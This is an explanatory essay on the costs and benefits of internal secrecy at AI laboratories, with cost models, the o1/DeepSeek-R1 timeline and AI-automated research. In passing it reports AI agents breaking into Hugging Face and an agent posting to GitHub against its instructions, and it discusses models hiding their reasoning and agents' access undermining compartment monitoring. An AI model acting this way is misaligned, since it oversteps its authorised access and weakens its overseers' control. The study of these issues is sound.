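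In August 2026, a senior OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources. That takes many engineers away from other work, but secrecy is probably only part of the reason. OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July, so some of these engineers may be working on how to contain its models. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, wrote that because competition is so intense, AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". In October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, which will probably strengthen the case for tighter rules.

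Since 2023, Anthropic has told staff about its compute multipliers only if they need them. Even so, The Indian Express says Anthropic tries to keep a fairly open research culture, because it attracts recruits and helps people develop new ideas. In late October 2026, a security start-up said it had got into Slack channels where Anthropic's employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic account records. If the start-up is right, Anthropic's staff still discuss some sensitive matters in ordinary work chats.

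Anthropic seems to worry most about model architectures. In the autumn of 2026 it agreed to give staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Anthropic's employees should share information with METR except in a few categories. One of these is architectures, which the company says have a high risk of leaking.

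Less is public about how Google divides its AI teams. In January 2026, a jury convicted a former employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about Google's AI technology, so at least one person there was able to collect a lot of it.

### Ten teams in two sealed groups

How much a barrier costs depends on which conversations it prevents. As an illustration, take a laboratory with ten teams. The number of possible pairs among n teams is n(n − 1)/2, so ten teams have

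10 × 9/2 = 45 links.

If the laboratory splits ten teams into two groups of five and forbids the groups to talk to each other, each group has 5 × 4/2 = 10 pairs of teams that can talk. That leaves 20 of the original 45 pairs, and each team can talk to four others instead of nine.

Most pairs of teams seldom have anything to discuss, so the laboratory loses less than half its productivity. If the boundaries between groups happen not to separate any teams that need to talk, it loses almost nothing. But the managers who draw the boundaries can't know all of those pairs in advance, and Dr. Chen can't ask about a method she has never heard of.

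Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest boundaries that a company might choose, including one between new model designs and methods for processing training data. But in Patel and Han's experiment, the gains from better data and better designs partly overlapped. Two teams in separate compartments could each measure their own gain correctly, and a manager who multiplied the results would get a total almost three times too high. To find the true total, somebody with access to both compartments has to test the improvements together.

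An optimizer can also depend on the model's design. For example, DeepSeek's attention design made one of Moonshot's optimizer fixes unnecessary. An optimizer team that could not see that design might have spent weeks on the fix.

The laboratory can pass questions between the groups through an official channel, but somebody has to answer them. If each of the 25 separated pairs sends one question a week, and each takes half a day to answer and check, the work takes 12.5 working days a week, or two and a half people working full-time. They have to understand the methods well enough to know what to leave out, so they will probably be researchers who could otherwise be running experiments.

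### Experiments that repeat a hidden result

Teams that can't see each other's results will also repeat some of them. As a second illustration, suppose that a tenth of a laboratory's experiments repeat a result that another compartment already has. If these experiments cost as much as the others, the laboratory wastes a tenth of its experiment compute. To learn as much as it would have without the repeats, it needs

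1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 times as much compute.

If a laboratory spent $3 billion a year on experiments, the waste would come to $300 million a year. That hypothetical budget is a little over half of what OpenAI spent on all its research and development compute in 2024.

The loss could be much smaller or larger. Researchers often start with small tests, and if the repeated experiments use a tenth of the average compute, the loss falls to 1%. It could rise well above 10% if one team hides the failure of a very large run and another team then repeats it. Teams in open organisations also repeat each other's work, because nobody reads everything. The Indian Express describes OpenAI's shared repository as dense and complicated, so a team could easily miss another team's result there. Only the extra repetition that compartments cause counts as isolation loss.

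Some repetition is useful, as the reruns of the AdamW comparisons showed. But a repeated experiment exposes a mistake only if someone compares the two results. Two teams that can't see each other's results can get different answers to the same question without learning that one must be wrong.

### Long waits for short experiments

Strict rules also slow down individual experiments. A researcher may need approval to run certain tests or use a new tool, and after a false alarm may have to wait for someone to unlock a workspace. The security team may forbid some experiments because they would take too much data out of the protected network. Researchers can discuss ideas with fewer colleagues, and they see fewer of the results that would help their own work. People who keep running into these obstacles will probably enjoy their jobs less, and a company that moved fast because its staff shared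 a purpose may lose some of both as its teams grow apart.

Introducing the rules also takes time. Staff discover they can no longer do something essential and ask for changes, so the security team has to keep revising its system. AI researchers are also used to gossiping about their work, and a company that has tolerated this for years can't easily stop it.

Waiting for approval slows research most when experiments are short. Suppose a test takes one day to run and one day to analyse, so a researcher can do 100 in a row in 200 working days. If each test also needs a day for approval, the number drops to about 67. If a test takes 20 days, as it might with living organisms, the same wait reduces the number only from 10 to about 9.5. AI researchers can prepare other tests while they wait, much as Feynman's computing group kept several problems going at once, but this doesn't help when the result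 of one test determines the next one.

The field also moves quickly. At the rate Amodei gave, a fourfold gain a year, a laboratory that gets all its improvements two weeks late needs

4^(2/52) ≈ 1.05 times as much compute

as it would have needed without the delay.

Secrecy between teams will probably do more harm in an AI laboratory than in a field where experiments are slower or cheaper. A cryptographer who unknowingly repeats a colleague's work loses time but uses up nothing the colleague needs. Repeating a large AI run can be very expensive, and it occupies chips that another team may be waiting for. Waiting for approval also matters more in AI research, because many tests are short enough for a day's delay to slow the work. The Manhattan Project had scarce materials too, but a day's delay mattered less when everyone was waiting months for uranium.

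### Why safety research may suffer more

Safety researchers, who study how to keep AI models from doing harm, may lose more from internal secrecy than the people who make the models more capable. A team developing a new optimizer can start with tiny models and needs the largest one only for the final tests. Safety researchers often need the most powerful model from the start. They have no theory that reliably predicts how it will behave, so they try different kinds of safety training and look for gaps in the systems that monitor it. Giving many people this much freedom to experiment on the model makes it easier to steal. Interpretability researchers may also want to export large amounts of data from inside the model, and a security team may refuse because the data might reveal too much about the weights.

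Much of this loss comes from protecting weights, so a laboratory could suffer it even if its teams told each other everything. Capabilities researchers also need very large models for methods that work only at scale, so the two kinds of research may differ less than they first appear to. But safety researchers can also need to know about secret designs, and this has already led to a serious conflict at OpenAI.

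Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, which helps people check what the models are doing. A new design could let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. According to The Wall Street Journal, Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, argued in the summer of 2026 that companies should agree not to pursue designs that hide the reasoning from people. To judge whether a new model hides its reasoning, a researcher may need to know how it works inside, which is one of OpenAI's most closely guarded secrets. Balesni says he had permission to discuss his proposal with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher outside the company, and sent him a version without company secrets.

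OpenAI later fired Balesni and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, after investigating a suspected leak about its designs. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says they violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and denies firing them for raising safety concerns. All three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. He is not a neutral witness, but if he is right, OpenAI is losing criticism that its rules allow.

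Companies may duplicate safety research as well. *On closed-door AI safety research* points out that if laboratories don't share it, each needs its own team for every problem. Strict compartments could cause the same duplication within one company, such as when two groups develop different models and can't tell each other which safety methods failed.

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements to let four outside organisations assess its models, on terms that resemble need-to-know rules. Each receives the code, data and models that its own assessment requires. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. They can't publish what they learn from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it another way. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,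 objects that the assessors are getting less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. An assessor who sees only part of the records may miss a problem that would be obvious from two parts together.

### Work that divides cleanly

Barriers do little harm when people can specify exactly what a piece of work must do without explaining what it is for. FlashAttention performs the same calculation as ordinary attention, only faster. Engineers who write such a program need to know the size of the inputs, the required output and the chip it will run on. They can check their program against a slower version without seeing the training data or the rest of the recipe. IBM could help Los Alamos for much the same reason.

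A boundary like this works only until somebody changes the design. If the model's designers invent a new kind of attention, the engineers have to learn about it before they can make it fast. The engineers may also know of a small change that would require much less computation, but they can suggest it only if they see the design early enough.

Even research on an important new method can succeed under strict secrecy rules. OpenAI developed o1 under the "everything or nothing" policy and was still the first company to release a reasoning model. A group with a clear goal and enough compute may not need to hear from many other teams. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have finished sooner if more of its staff had been able to help.

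## Whether isolation costs the laboratory more than exclusion costs its rivals

OpenAI's strict secrecy rules for o1 slowed some of its own teams but gave it a period as the only company with reasoning models. Outsiders can date the start and end of that advantage fairly well, which is rare for an AI secret.

### From Q* to DeepSeek-R1

The project first came to public attention in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and took him back a few days later. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) reported that several researchers had written to the board before the dismissal to warn of a powerful discovery. After Reuters asked about it, OpenAI acknowledged a project called Q* in an internal email, and Fortune (2023) reported that Q* could pass basic mathematical tests. The competition problems that o1 later solved are much harder,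 so OpenAI must have spent part of the next ten months developing the method and not just hiding it.

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024. In its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company explained that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to make better use of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. A graph showed that accuracy rose as OpenAI used more compute for this training and as the model used more on each problem. The company did not publish the algorithm or the training data. It also hid the raw chains of thought from users, giving "competitive advantage" as one of the reasons. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI did not want rivals to train models on o1's reasoning. Within a month, three OpenAI researchers discussed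 o1's use of reinforcement learning in a public talk, also called *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024).

DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 on 20 January 2025 and let anyone download the weights and use them commercially. The company claimed that R1 performed as well as o1. This was roughly fair, since R1 beat o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*.

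The accompanying paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains the method. A first version, R1-Zero, learned without examples of human reasoning. It got one reward for a correct final answer and another for writing its reasoning between the required markers. During training, its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. OpenAI had reported 74% for o1 and about 45% for o1-preview, the version people could use in September. The paper also gives the learning rate, the number of answers per question (16) and the number of training steps (10,400).

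A published method of similar strength appeared about fourteen months after the Reuters story and 4.3 months after o1-preview.

DeepSeek may have had some help. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, saw "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but gave no details. DeepSeek later denied that R1 had learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. It accepted that its base model had learned from web pages, which contain some text generated by other companies' models. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, could not rule out copying, but thought other groups' attempts to reproduce the method showed that it probably works without copying. DeepSeek had also published its reinforcement-learning algorithm in 2024,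 so it was already working on the problem. It's harder to know how much the o1 announcement helped by showing that the approach was worth a lot of compute.

The method was cheap to use. DeepSeek put the cost of R1's extra training at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. These figures leave out earlier experiments and the cost of buying the chips, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate of well over $500 million for DeepSeek's hardware. But a company that already had a good base model and the chips could easily afford the extra training, so the need for compute did little to protect this secret.

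### Secrets that a product gives away

OpenAI could have kept the approach secret for longer only by delaying o1. If it had waited another six months, until March 2025, it would have lost half a year of sales and user feedback. The wait would also have delayed DeepSeek if DeepSeek needed the announcement as a hint. Otherwise, DeepSeek would have released the first reasoning model, two months before OpenAI.

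A laboratory can sell a product and still keep secrets that the product doesn't readily reveal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others for years, and that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer some of them, such as reasoning models. Negative results, by contrast, are hard to see from outside. Buck Shlegeris thinks OpenAI's staff knew long before others that simply scaling up reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps would not bring massive gains. A rival that didn't know this could have used a lot of compute finding out.

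Outsiders can rarely tell when a laboratory discovered a secret of this kind, or whether a rival has it too. The secrets with known dates are mostly those revealed by a product or a paper. The o1 story therefore probably makes AI secrets look shorter-lived than they are.

### How far open-weight models trail

Estimates of the gap between open-weight and closed models cover the whole field, not just one secret. Epoch AI, which compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks, earlier estimated that the best open-weight models were three months behind on average. In May 2026 it found that the gap had averaged four months since January, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025.

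The gap is larger for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of assembling furniture from photographs and six to seven months in cyber capabilities, both from the autumn of 2026. In July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in its 2025 tests. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) notes that the 2025 tests were internal and their detailed results are not public, so it is hard to check whether the lag has shortened.

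Researchers calculate most of these figures retrospectively, by taking a new open-weight model and finding when a closed model first did as well. For example, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Both scored about 51 on the index he used, but the best closed model had by then reached 60, and nobody could know when an open-weight model would do the same. A laboratory that wants to know how long its newest model will stay ahead needs the time from that model's release until an open-weight model matches it, which it can measure only once the lead is over. The two measures are easy to confuse in retrospect. *How far behind are open models?* asks whether the 4.3 months between o1-preview and R1 should count as the gap at the start or the end of that period.

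Distillation can make the gap in methods look smaller than it is. Suppose a closed laboratory releases a model in January, and an open-weight developer matches it in May by training on its answers. The developer seems to be four months behind. But if its own methods would not have reached that level until the following January, it is a year behind in methods, and it will need another model's answers to train its next model.

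DeepSeek's smaller models show how much training on a stronger model's outputs can help. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model on R1's outputs, and in DeepSeek's own tests it beat OpenAI's o1-mini on every benchmark. Another model of the same size, which learned from its own attempts instead, did much worse, scoring 47% on AIME.

If the closed laboratories stopped selling access to their best models, open-weight developers could no longer train on those models' outputs, and the hidden gap between the two groups would become visible. But the closed laboratories would also lose their customers for those models.

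Compute can have the opposite effect. A developer with fewer chips may trail by several months even if its methods are just as good. So if open-weight developers lag by four months, the closed laboratories' secrets could be holding them back by more or less than that.

### What Shlegeris's 2.5 months measure

Shlegeris estimated what an outside safety researcher misses by imagining a crystal ball that showed him everything he would know n months later. He asked how large n would have to be for the ball to help him as much as a job at a frontier company. He chose 2.5 months, which is close to the median view of the company staff he has asked.

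He wants to know how to make AI go well, including how companies train a model's character, how they deal with signs that a model is misaligned, and which people he could trust to make good decisions under pressure. Little of that would help a competitor build a better model, so his figure is a poor guide to a laboratory's technical lead. He thinks none of the publicly known changes in model design since GPT-1, the first of OpenAI's GPT language models, matters much for understanding alignment.

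He would also learn less from such a job than most outsiders would, because he already hears a lot of gossip. And he would see only one company's secrets.

### A break-even calculation

A simple model can illustrate when secrecy would be worthwhile for a laboratory, but all its numbers are assumptions because nobody has measured the real values.

Suppose a laboratory has one equal rival, and a share s of the rival's progress comes from the laboratory's ideas. If the laboratory stops publishing, its ideas reach the rival d months late, through rediscovery, leaks or people who change jobs. Secrecy also slows the laboratory's own research by a fraction c, for instance because its teams repeat each other's experiments.

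Let s be 0.2 and d be 6. For the first six months, the rival advances at 80% of its old speed. Then the first delayed ideas arrive, the rest follow at the usual rate, and the rival is back at full speed. It stays

s × d = 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 months

behind where it would have been, but it doesn't fall any further behind. The laboratory's own loss keeps growing, and after t months it comes to c × t. The two losses are equal when

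t = (s × d)/c.

If c is 0.05, that happens after 24 months. If c is 0.2, it happens after six.

| Months since the laboratory closed | Rival's loss | Laboratory's lead if c = 0.05 | Laboratory's lead if c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 0.6 | −1.2 |
| 24 | 1.2 | 0 | −3.6 |
| 36 | 1.2 | −0.6 | −6.0 |

(All losses and leads are in months of progress at the normal speed.)

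With the larger slowdown, the laboratory never gets ahead, because it and its rival each lose a fifth of their speed and then the rival recovers. In this model, secrecy can give the laboratory a lead only if s is larger than c.

With the smaller slowdown, the laboratory is ahead for two years, but never by more than 0.9 months. That lead could still be worthwhile if it lets the laboratory release a product first and win customers who then stay. Otherwise, the laboratory gains little from its secrecy. If it starts publishing again, the rival gets the withheld ideas and makes up the 1.2 months it lost, but the laboratory can't recover its own lost progress.

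Other reasonable numbers give very different answers. Aschenbrenner's example of a 10% slowdown cuts the 24 months to 12. The history of reasoning models suggests more than one value for d. If OpenAI would otherwise have published in November 2023, the delay until R1 was 14 months. With s at 0.2 and c at 0.05, secrecy would benefit the laboratory for 56 months. If only the 4.3 months after o1-preview count, it would do so for about 17 months. A single method is also a poor guide to how fast ideas generally spread, and some closed competitors may have worked out this method before DeepSeek published it.

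### Three laboratories that all close

Now suppose that there are three equal laboratories, and each gets a fifth of its progress from each of the other two. If all three stop publishing, each one loses

2 × 1.2 = 2.4 months

of the others' ideas and gains nothing on them, because they have lost just as much. A university group or start-up that relied equally on all three loses 3.6 months. Each laboratory has therefore gained 1.2 months on outsiders and given up 2.4 months of progress to do it.

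With c at 0.05, the slowdown sets a laboratory back another 1.2 months over two years, bringing its total loss to 3.6 months. The outsiders lose the same amount, so the laboratory no longer has an advantage over them.

A laboratory that resumed publishing on its own would immediately give each of its two rivals 1.2 months of progress and regain only 5% of its speed, so it would need two years to make up the difference. If all three resumed publishing together, each would immediately recover 2.4 months. But such an agreement is hard to check, because a laboratory could publish its minor results and keep the best ones secret.

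The three laboratories could also share their ideas privately with one another. They would regain the same 2.4 months, while outsiders would remain 3.6 months behind. This would suit the laboratories better than publishing, at least for the first few years, though competition authorities might object. Each laboratory would also have to trust the employees of two other companies with its secrets.

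### Whether the cost of secrecy grows

In the model, secrecy slows a laboratory by the same fraction every month. The American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz thought that the damage gets worse over time. In his 1989 essay "The Weapon of Openness", he argued that open research strengthens a country because critics find its mistakes. He thought that secrecy may help for a while, but that it protects more errors and corruption the longer it lasts.

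People who doubt that secrecy makes an organisation steadily worse at technical work point to the NSA and many defence contractors, which have worked in secret for decades and were not obviously much worse at it in the 1980s than in the 1950s. This is weak evidence, because their budgets may have grown enough to hide a decline, and nobody knows how well they would have done in the open. The doubters accept that secrecy harms the work, but reply that anyone who believes in a steady decline ought to be able to show one.

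The difference matters a good deal in the break-even model. Three versions of the laboratory's loss, set against the same gain of 1.2 months, give three different results:

- The loss happens once. If new approval rules make every improvement arrive two weeks late, the laboratory loses about half a month and then goes on at its old speed. It keeps a lead of about 0.7 months for as long as its secrets stay equally hard to get.
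- The slowdown is constant. If duplicated experiments cost the laboratory 5% of its speed every month, its lead is gone after 24 months.
- The slowdown grows. If it starts at 5% and rises by another five percentage points a year, as good researchers leave and mistakes pile up, the lead is gone after about 15 months.

So secrecy that slows a laboratory's progress at a constant rate will eventually do the laboratory more harm than good, if it sets the rival back only once. The NSA is a poor comparison here, because it can gain something new from an old secret every day. If it can read a foreign government's messages, it keeps learning from them until that government changes its cipher. An AI laboratory's hidden method also keeps saving compute, but it stops being an advantage over a rival once the rival has it too.

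Nobody outside the laboratories knows which of the three versions is most accurate. The laboratories probably suffer some of each kind of loss, since waiting for approval is mostly a loss of the first kind and duplicated experiments are a loss of the second. Anthropic has had need-to-know rules since 2023, but it has grown so fast that a moderate slowdown would be hard to notice.

### Leads that grow and leads that shrink

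A lead might also grow by itself, because a company with the best model attracts more customers, and their money buys more compute for the next one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the advantage from an important insight as compounding across model generations. But a method that improves every generation by the same amount gives only a steady lead. The lead grows only if the developer turns its early success into faster research.

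Suppose it does, and the lead grows each month by a fraction r of its current size, while the slowdown takes away 0.05 months. Starting from 1.2 months, the lead keeps growing only if

r × 1.2 > 0.05,

which means that r must be above roughly 4.2% a month, or more than 60% a year. If r is 3%, the lead still disappears, but only after about three and a half years. With a slowdown of 20%, r would have to be almost 17% a month. A small difference in r can therefore decide whether secrecy pays for good or only for a time.

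So far, leads in AI don't seem to have grown like this. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. If leads compounded strongly, the gap should have become much larger by now, especially since American companies also had better access to chips. But the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were only about four months behind in early 2026.

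Followers catch up partly by copying what has worked elsewhere. A secretive laboratory that had fallen behind could do the same, so its loss would not grow forever as the formula c × t implies. After three years of secrecy with a 20% slowdown, a well-funded laboratory would probably be less than the calculated six months behind, unless its rivals had become just as secretive.

### Which rivals secrecy delays

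Rivals also differ in how much a secret delays them, and the laboratory may delay its most dangerous competitor the least. A small competitor, short of compute, may gain less from a method and take longer to discover it. If s falls to 0.1 and d rises to 12, the secret still sets it back 1.2 months. A rival with as many chips as the laboratory might find the method in three months. With s at 0.2, it falls back by only 0.6 months, and secrecy stops benefiting the laboratory after 12 months instead of 24.

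Commey makes a similar point about finished models, that withholding one delays only those who have no other way to get it. He asks whether society, rather than the developer, gains when a developer refuses to let people download a powerful model, but the central idea also applies to methods.

In his model, each group finds a substitute at some average rate λ per year. The chance that it still has none after t years is

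e^(−λt)

and the average wait is 1/λ years. If a group has several independent ways of finding a substitute, their rates add up. Suppose a rival would need a year on average to rediscover a method, and would also wait a year on average for a leak or a talkative new employee. Each rate is 1, the total is 2, and the average wait is six months.

Stricter security can achieve only so much, because it cannot stop the rival from rediscovering the method. If the laboratory prevents half of the leaks, the total rate drops to 1.5 a year and the average wait rises to eight months. With s at 0.2, the extra two months set the rival back by another 0.4 months. If the new rules slow the laboratory by a further 5%, they cancel that gain within eight months.

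In one of Commey's examples, a fast group finds substitutes at a rate of 2 a year and a slow group at a rate of 0.5. After a year, the fast group has a 14% chance of still having no substitute, and the slow group has a 61% chance. If a substitute would be equally useful to both, the slow group loses about 4.5 times as much from withholding. But if it would be five times as useful to the fast group, that group loses slightly more, 0.68 against 0.61. A large competitor could be in that position if it can apply a stolen method to far bigger training runs than a university can. A laboratory may then have good reason to hide a method from a strong rival, even if the rival will probably find it within the year.

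Commey's rates are assumptions, like s, d and c. His model also treats each group's wait as independent of the others', but R1 is a clear exception. When DeepSeek published its method, companies and universities got it on the same day, including groups that might have needed years to find it themselves. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 might have been inspired by R1 in some way.

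So how long a method stays secret can depend on whether anyone who rediscovers it publishes it, as DeepSeek did. If the developers that now publish stopped, outsiders would have to wait for a leak or find each method on their own, and the assumed delay of six months would be too short. With a delay of 12 months, each of the three closed laboratories would lose 4.8 months of the others' ideas, and outsiders would lose 7.2 months. The laboratories' advantage over outsiders would double to 2.4 months, but the progress they gave up to get it would also double.

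## How automated research changes the cost

Unlike any earlier secret programme, AI laboratories make a product that can do part of their research. A finished atomic bomb couldn't help calculate how to build a better one, but a frontier model can write the code for an experiment, monitor the training run and analyse the results, and its maker can run thousands of copies at once.

Secrecy may hinder research less if copies of AI models can replace the colleagues and recruits that a secretive laboratory has to do without. It may also hinder it more, because a security rule that keeps staff from using the models now takes away much of their productivity.

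### AI workers in a closed compartment

An AI agent is a model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a code editor. Stern's figures suggest that a laboratory would have to pay a scientist extra to keep work secret. It doesn't have to pay an agent extra, because an agent has no career to protect. A competitor can't hire an agent away either, although someone could steal the model.

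Agents also make it easier to divide a laboratory into sealed groups. A laboratory with ten sealed groups needs ten specialists in chip software, or one specialist with access to all ten groups. With agents, it can put a copy of the same model in each group, show each copy only that group's files and delete the records afterwards. Agents could also help answer questions between groups, which kept two and a half researchers busy in the earlier example of ten teams in two sealed groups. An agent could draft the answers in minutes, and a person would only have to check that they revealed no secrets.

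If agents do the routine work, fewer people need to know a secret. In the earlier example, a secret that 100 people knew had about a 10% chance of leaking in a year. If 20 people and many agents can do the same work, the chance falls to about 2%, not counting leaks through the agents.

Junior people's share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs*. By Bostrom's argument, a laboratory that hires fewer young researchers may lose less by forbidding publication. But Anthropic's technical teams kept growing, according to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), so the number of people who could leak something has probably not fallen. Anthropic was also reorganising at the time, and its study cannot show that AI caused the change in hiring.

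Agents are less useful as a replacement for outside critics. Suppose a reviewer has an even chance of missing a flaw in an experiment. Five reviewers who judge independently will all miss it only

0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

of the time. Five copies of one model will tend to miss the same things, and if they always agree, the chance stays at 50%. A laboratory could ask a competitor's model for a second opinion, but it would then have to show the secret work to a system on the competitor's computers.

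### How much research AI does now

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from below 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). People still supervise this work, and Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

The same month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it now had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to release a model.

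Agents still need a lot of help. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) estimated how often they finish tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, so agents still fail to finish about two-thirds of these longer tasks without help. Part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to hand over.

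The success rate also depends on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, but at only 35% of those to launch one and 25% of those to write software for serving models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that they also succeeded at answering 72% of technical questions, but at only 29% of jobs building environments for training and testing models. A closed laboratory can therefore use agents to replace some of the colleagues a researcher would otherwise ask for help, but it can't yet rely on them to build the secret training tasks that nobody outside can check.

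Most of the important ideas still come from people. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026), OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, researchers on the main training stage said they worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said an idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. In a July 2026 test by Kirgis and colleagues, human authors rejected the papers that agents had produced on their research questions.

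The strongest outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing its researchers. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the rate of improvement had risen 1.9-fold. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

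Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thinks the true speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the speedup. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR got a speedup of only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. That may mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that the company tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than others do.

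### What strict security would take away

METR's estimates give a rough idea of what a laboratory would lose if its rules stopped researchers from using AI altogether. Suppose it works at twice its old pace and AI supplies 80% of the increase. Without AI its pace would fall from 2 to

1 + 0.2 × (2 − 1) = 1.2,

which is a slowdown of 40%. If the speedup is 1.3 or 3 instead, and AI's share of it stays the same, the slowdown is about 18% or 53%. The break-even model's milder case assumed that secrecy slows a laboratory by 5%.

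No laboratory has to go that far. RAND's fourth security level bans outside coding assistants for developers working with sensitive insights, and only when the service communicates with another company. OpenAI can run Codex on its own machines. The ban would harm a smaller developer much more if its staff rely on a competitor's model.

Even a laboratory that runs its own agents would have to work around several of the rules that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe. On a network with no internet connection, an agent can't look up online documentation or download a new software package. At the fourth level, laboratories should also minimise or eliminate services that several compartments share, which could be expensive. Suppose each of five compartments uses 100 chips for its agents on a normal day and 300 on its busiest. If their busiest days never coincide, a shared system needs 700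 chips, while five separate systems need 1,500, many of which will stand idle unless the compartments find other work for them.

Another rule, at the second level, limits the use of sensitive insights as training data for models that outsiders can question. An assistant that has learned the company's methods would be especially useful to its researchers, but the company could not safely sell it. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reports that Google had such an internal assistant, "Gemini for Google", trained on its private data. Maintaining separate internal and public versions takes extra work.

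OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its people. In a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024. These trades were hypothetical, and METR (2026) noted in May that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately. It also criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Still, researchers who would rather lose 40% of their team than their agents are unlikely to accept a security rule that takes the agents away.

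At Anthropic, agents already spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person, according to Business Today, and the share of sessions spent setting up and supervising AI rose from 10% to 22% between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. In some teams, reading everything Claude produced would take more than half the working week. At OpenAI, more than two-thirds of researchers run at least four agents at once. Agents would wait even longer if two people had to approve each request for sensitive data, as they do for Dr. Chen's requests at level 4.

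Laboratories could avoid the waiting by giving agents broad access, but this weakens the compartments. A researcher with permission to read a large code repository will look at a small part of it, whereas an agent can search all of it in an afternoon and combine what it finds in one document. At RAND's third level, repeated copying from several compartments to one place should set off an alert, yet an agent that compares results across projects must do much the same thing. The security team must either restrict the agent or get used to ignoring the alerts.

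Agents can also leak secrets by mistake, and they run so often that even a rare mistake matters. If one run in a million exposes something and a laboratory starts 100,000 runs a day, it will have a leak about every ten days. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that an agent had posted to the public code-sharing site GitHub against its instructions.

### Models that only the laboratory can use

A laboratory doesn't have to sell its best research model. AI Frontiers argued in 2025 that companies had a growing incentive to keep such models to themselves, because selling them would also speed up competitors' research. A rival might rediscover a secret training method within months but still lack the model that the laboratory had used in the meantime. The model's weights are also easier to guard than a training method.

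Anthropic had several such models in the autumn of 2026. METR examined three unreleased ones that had finished training between July and October. In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people answered them quickly and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

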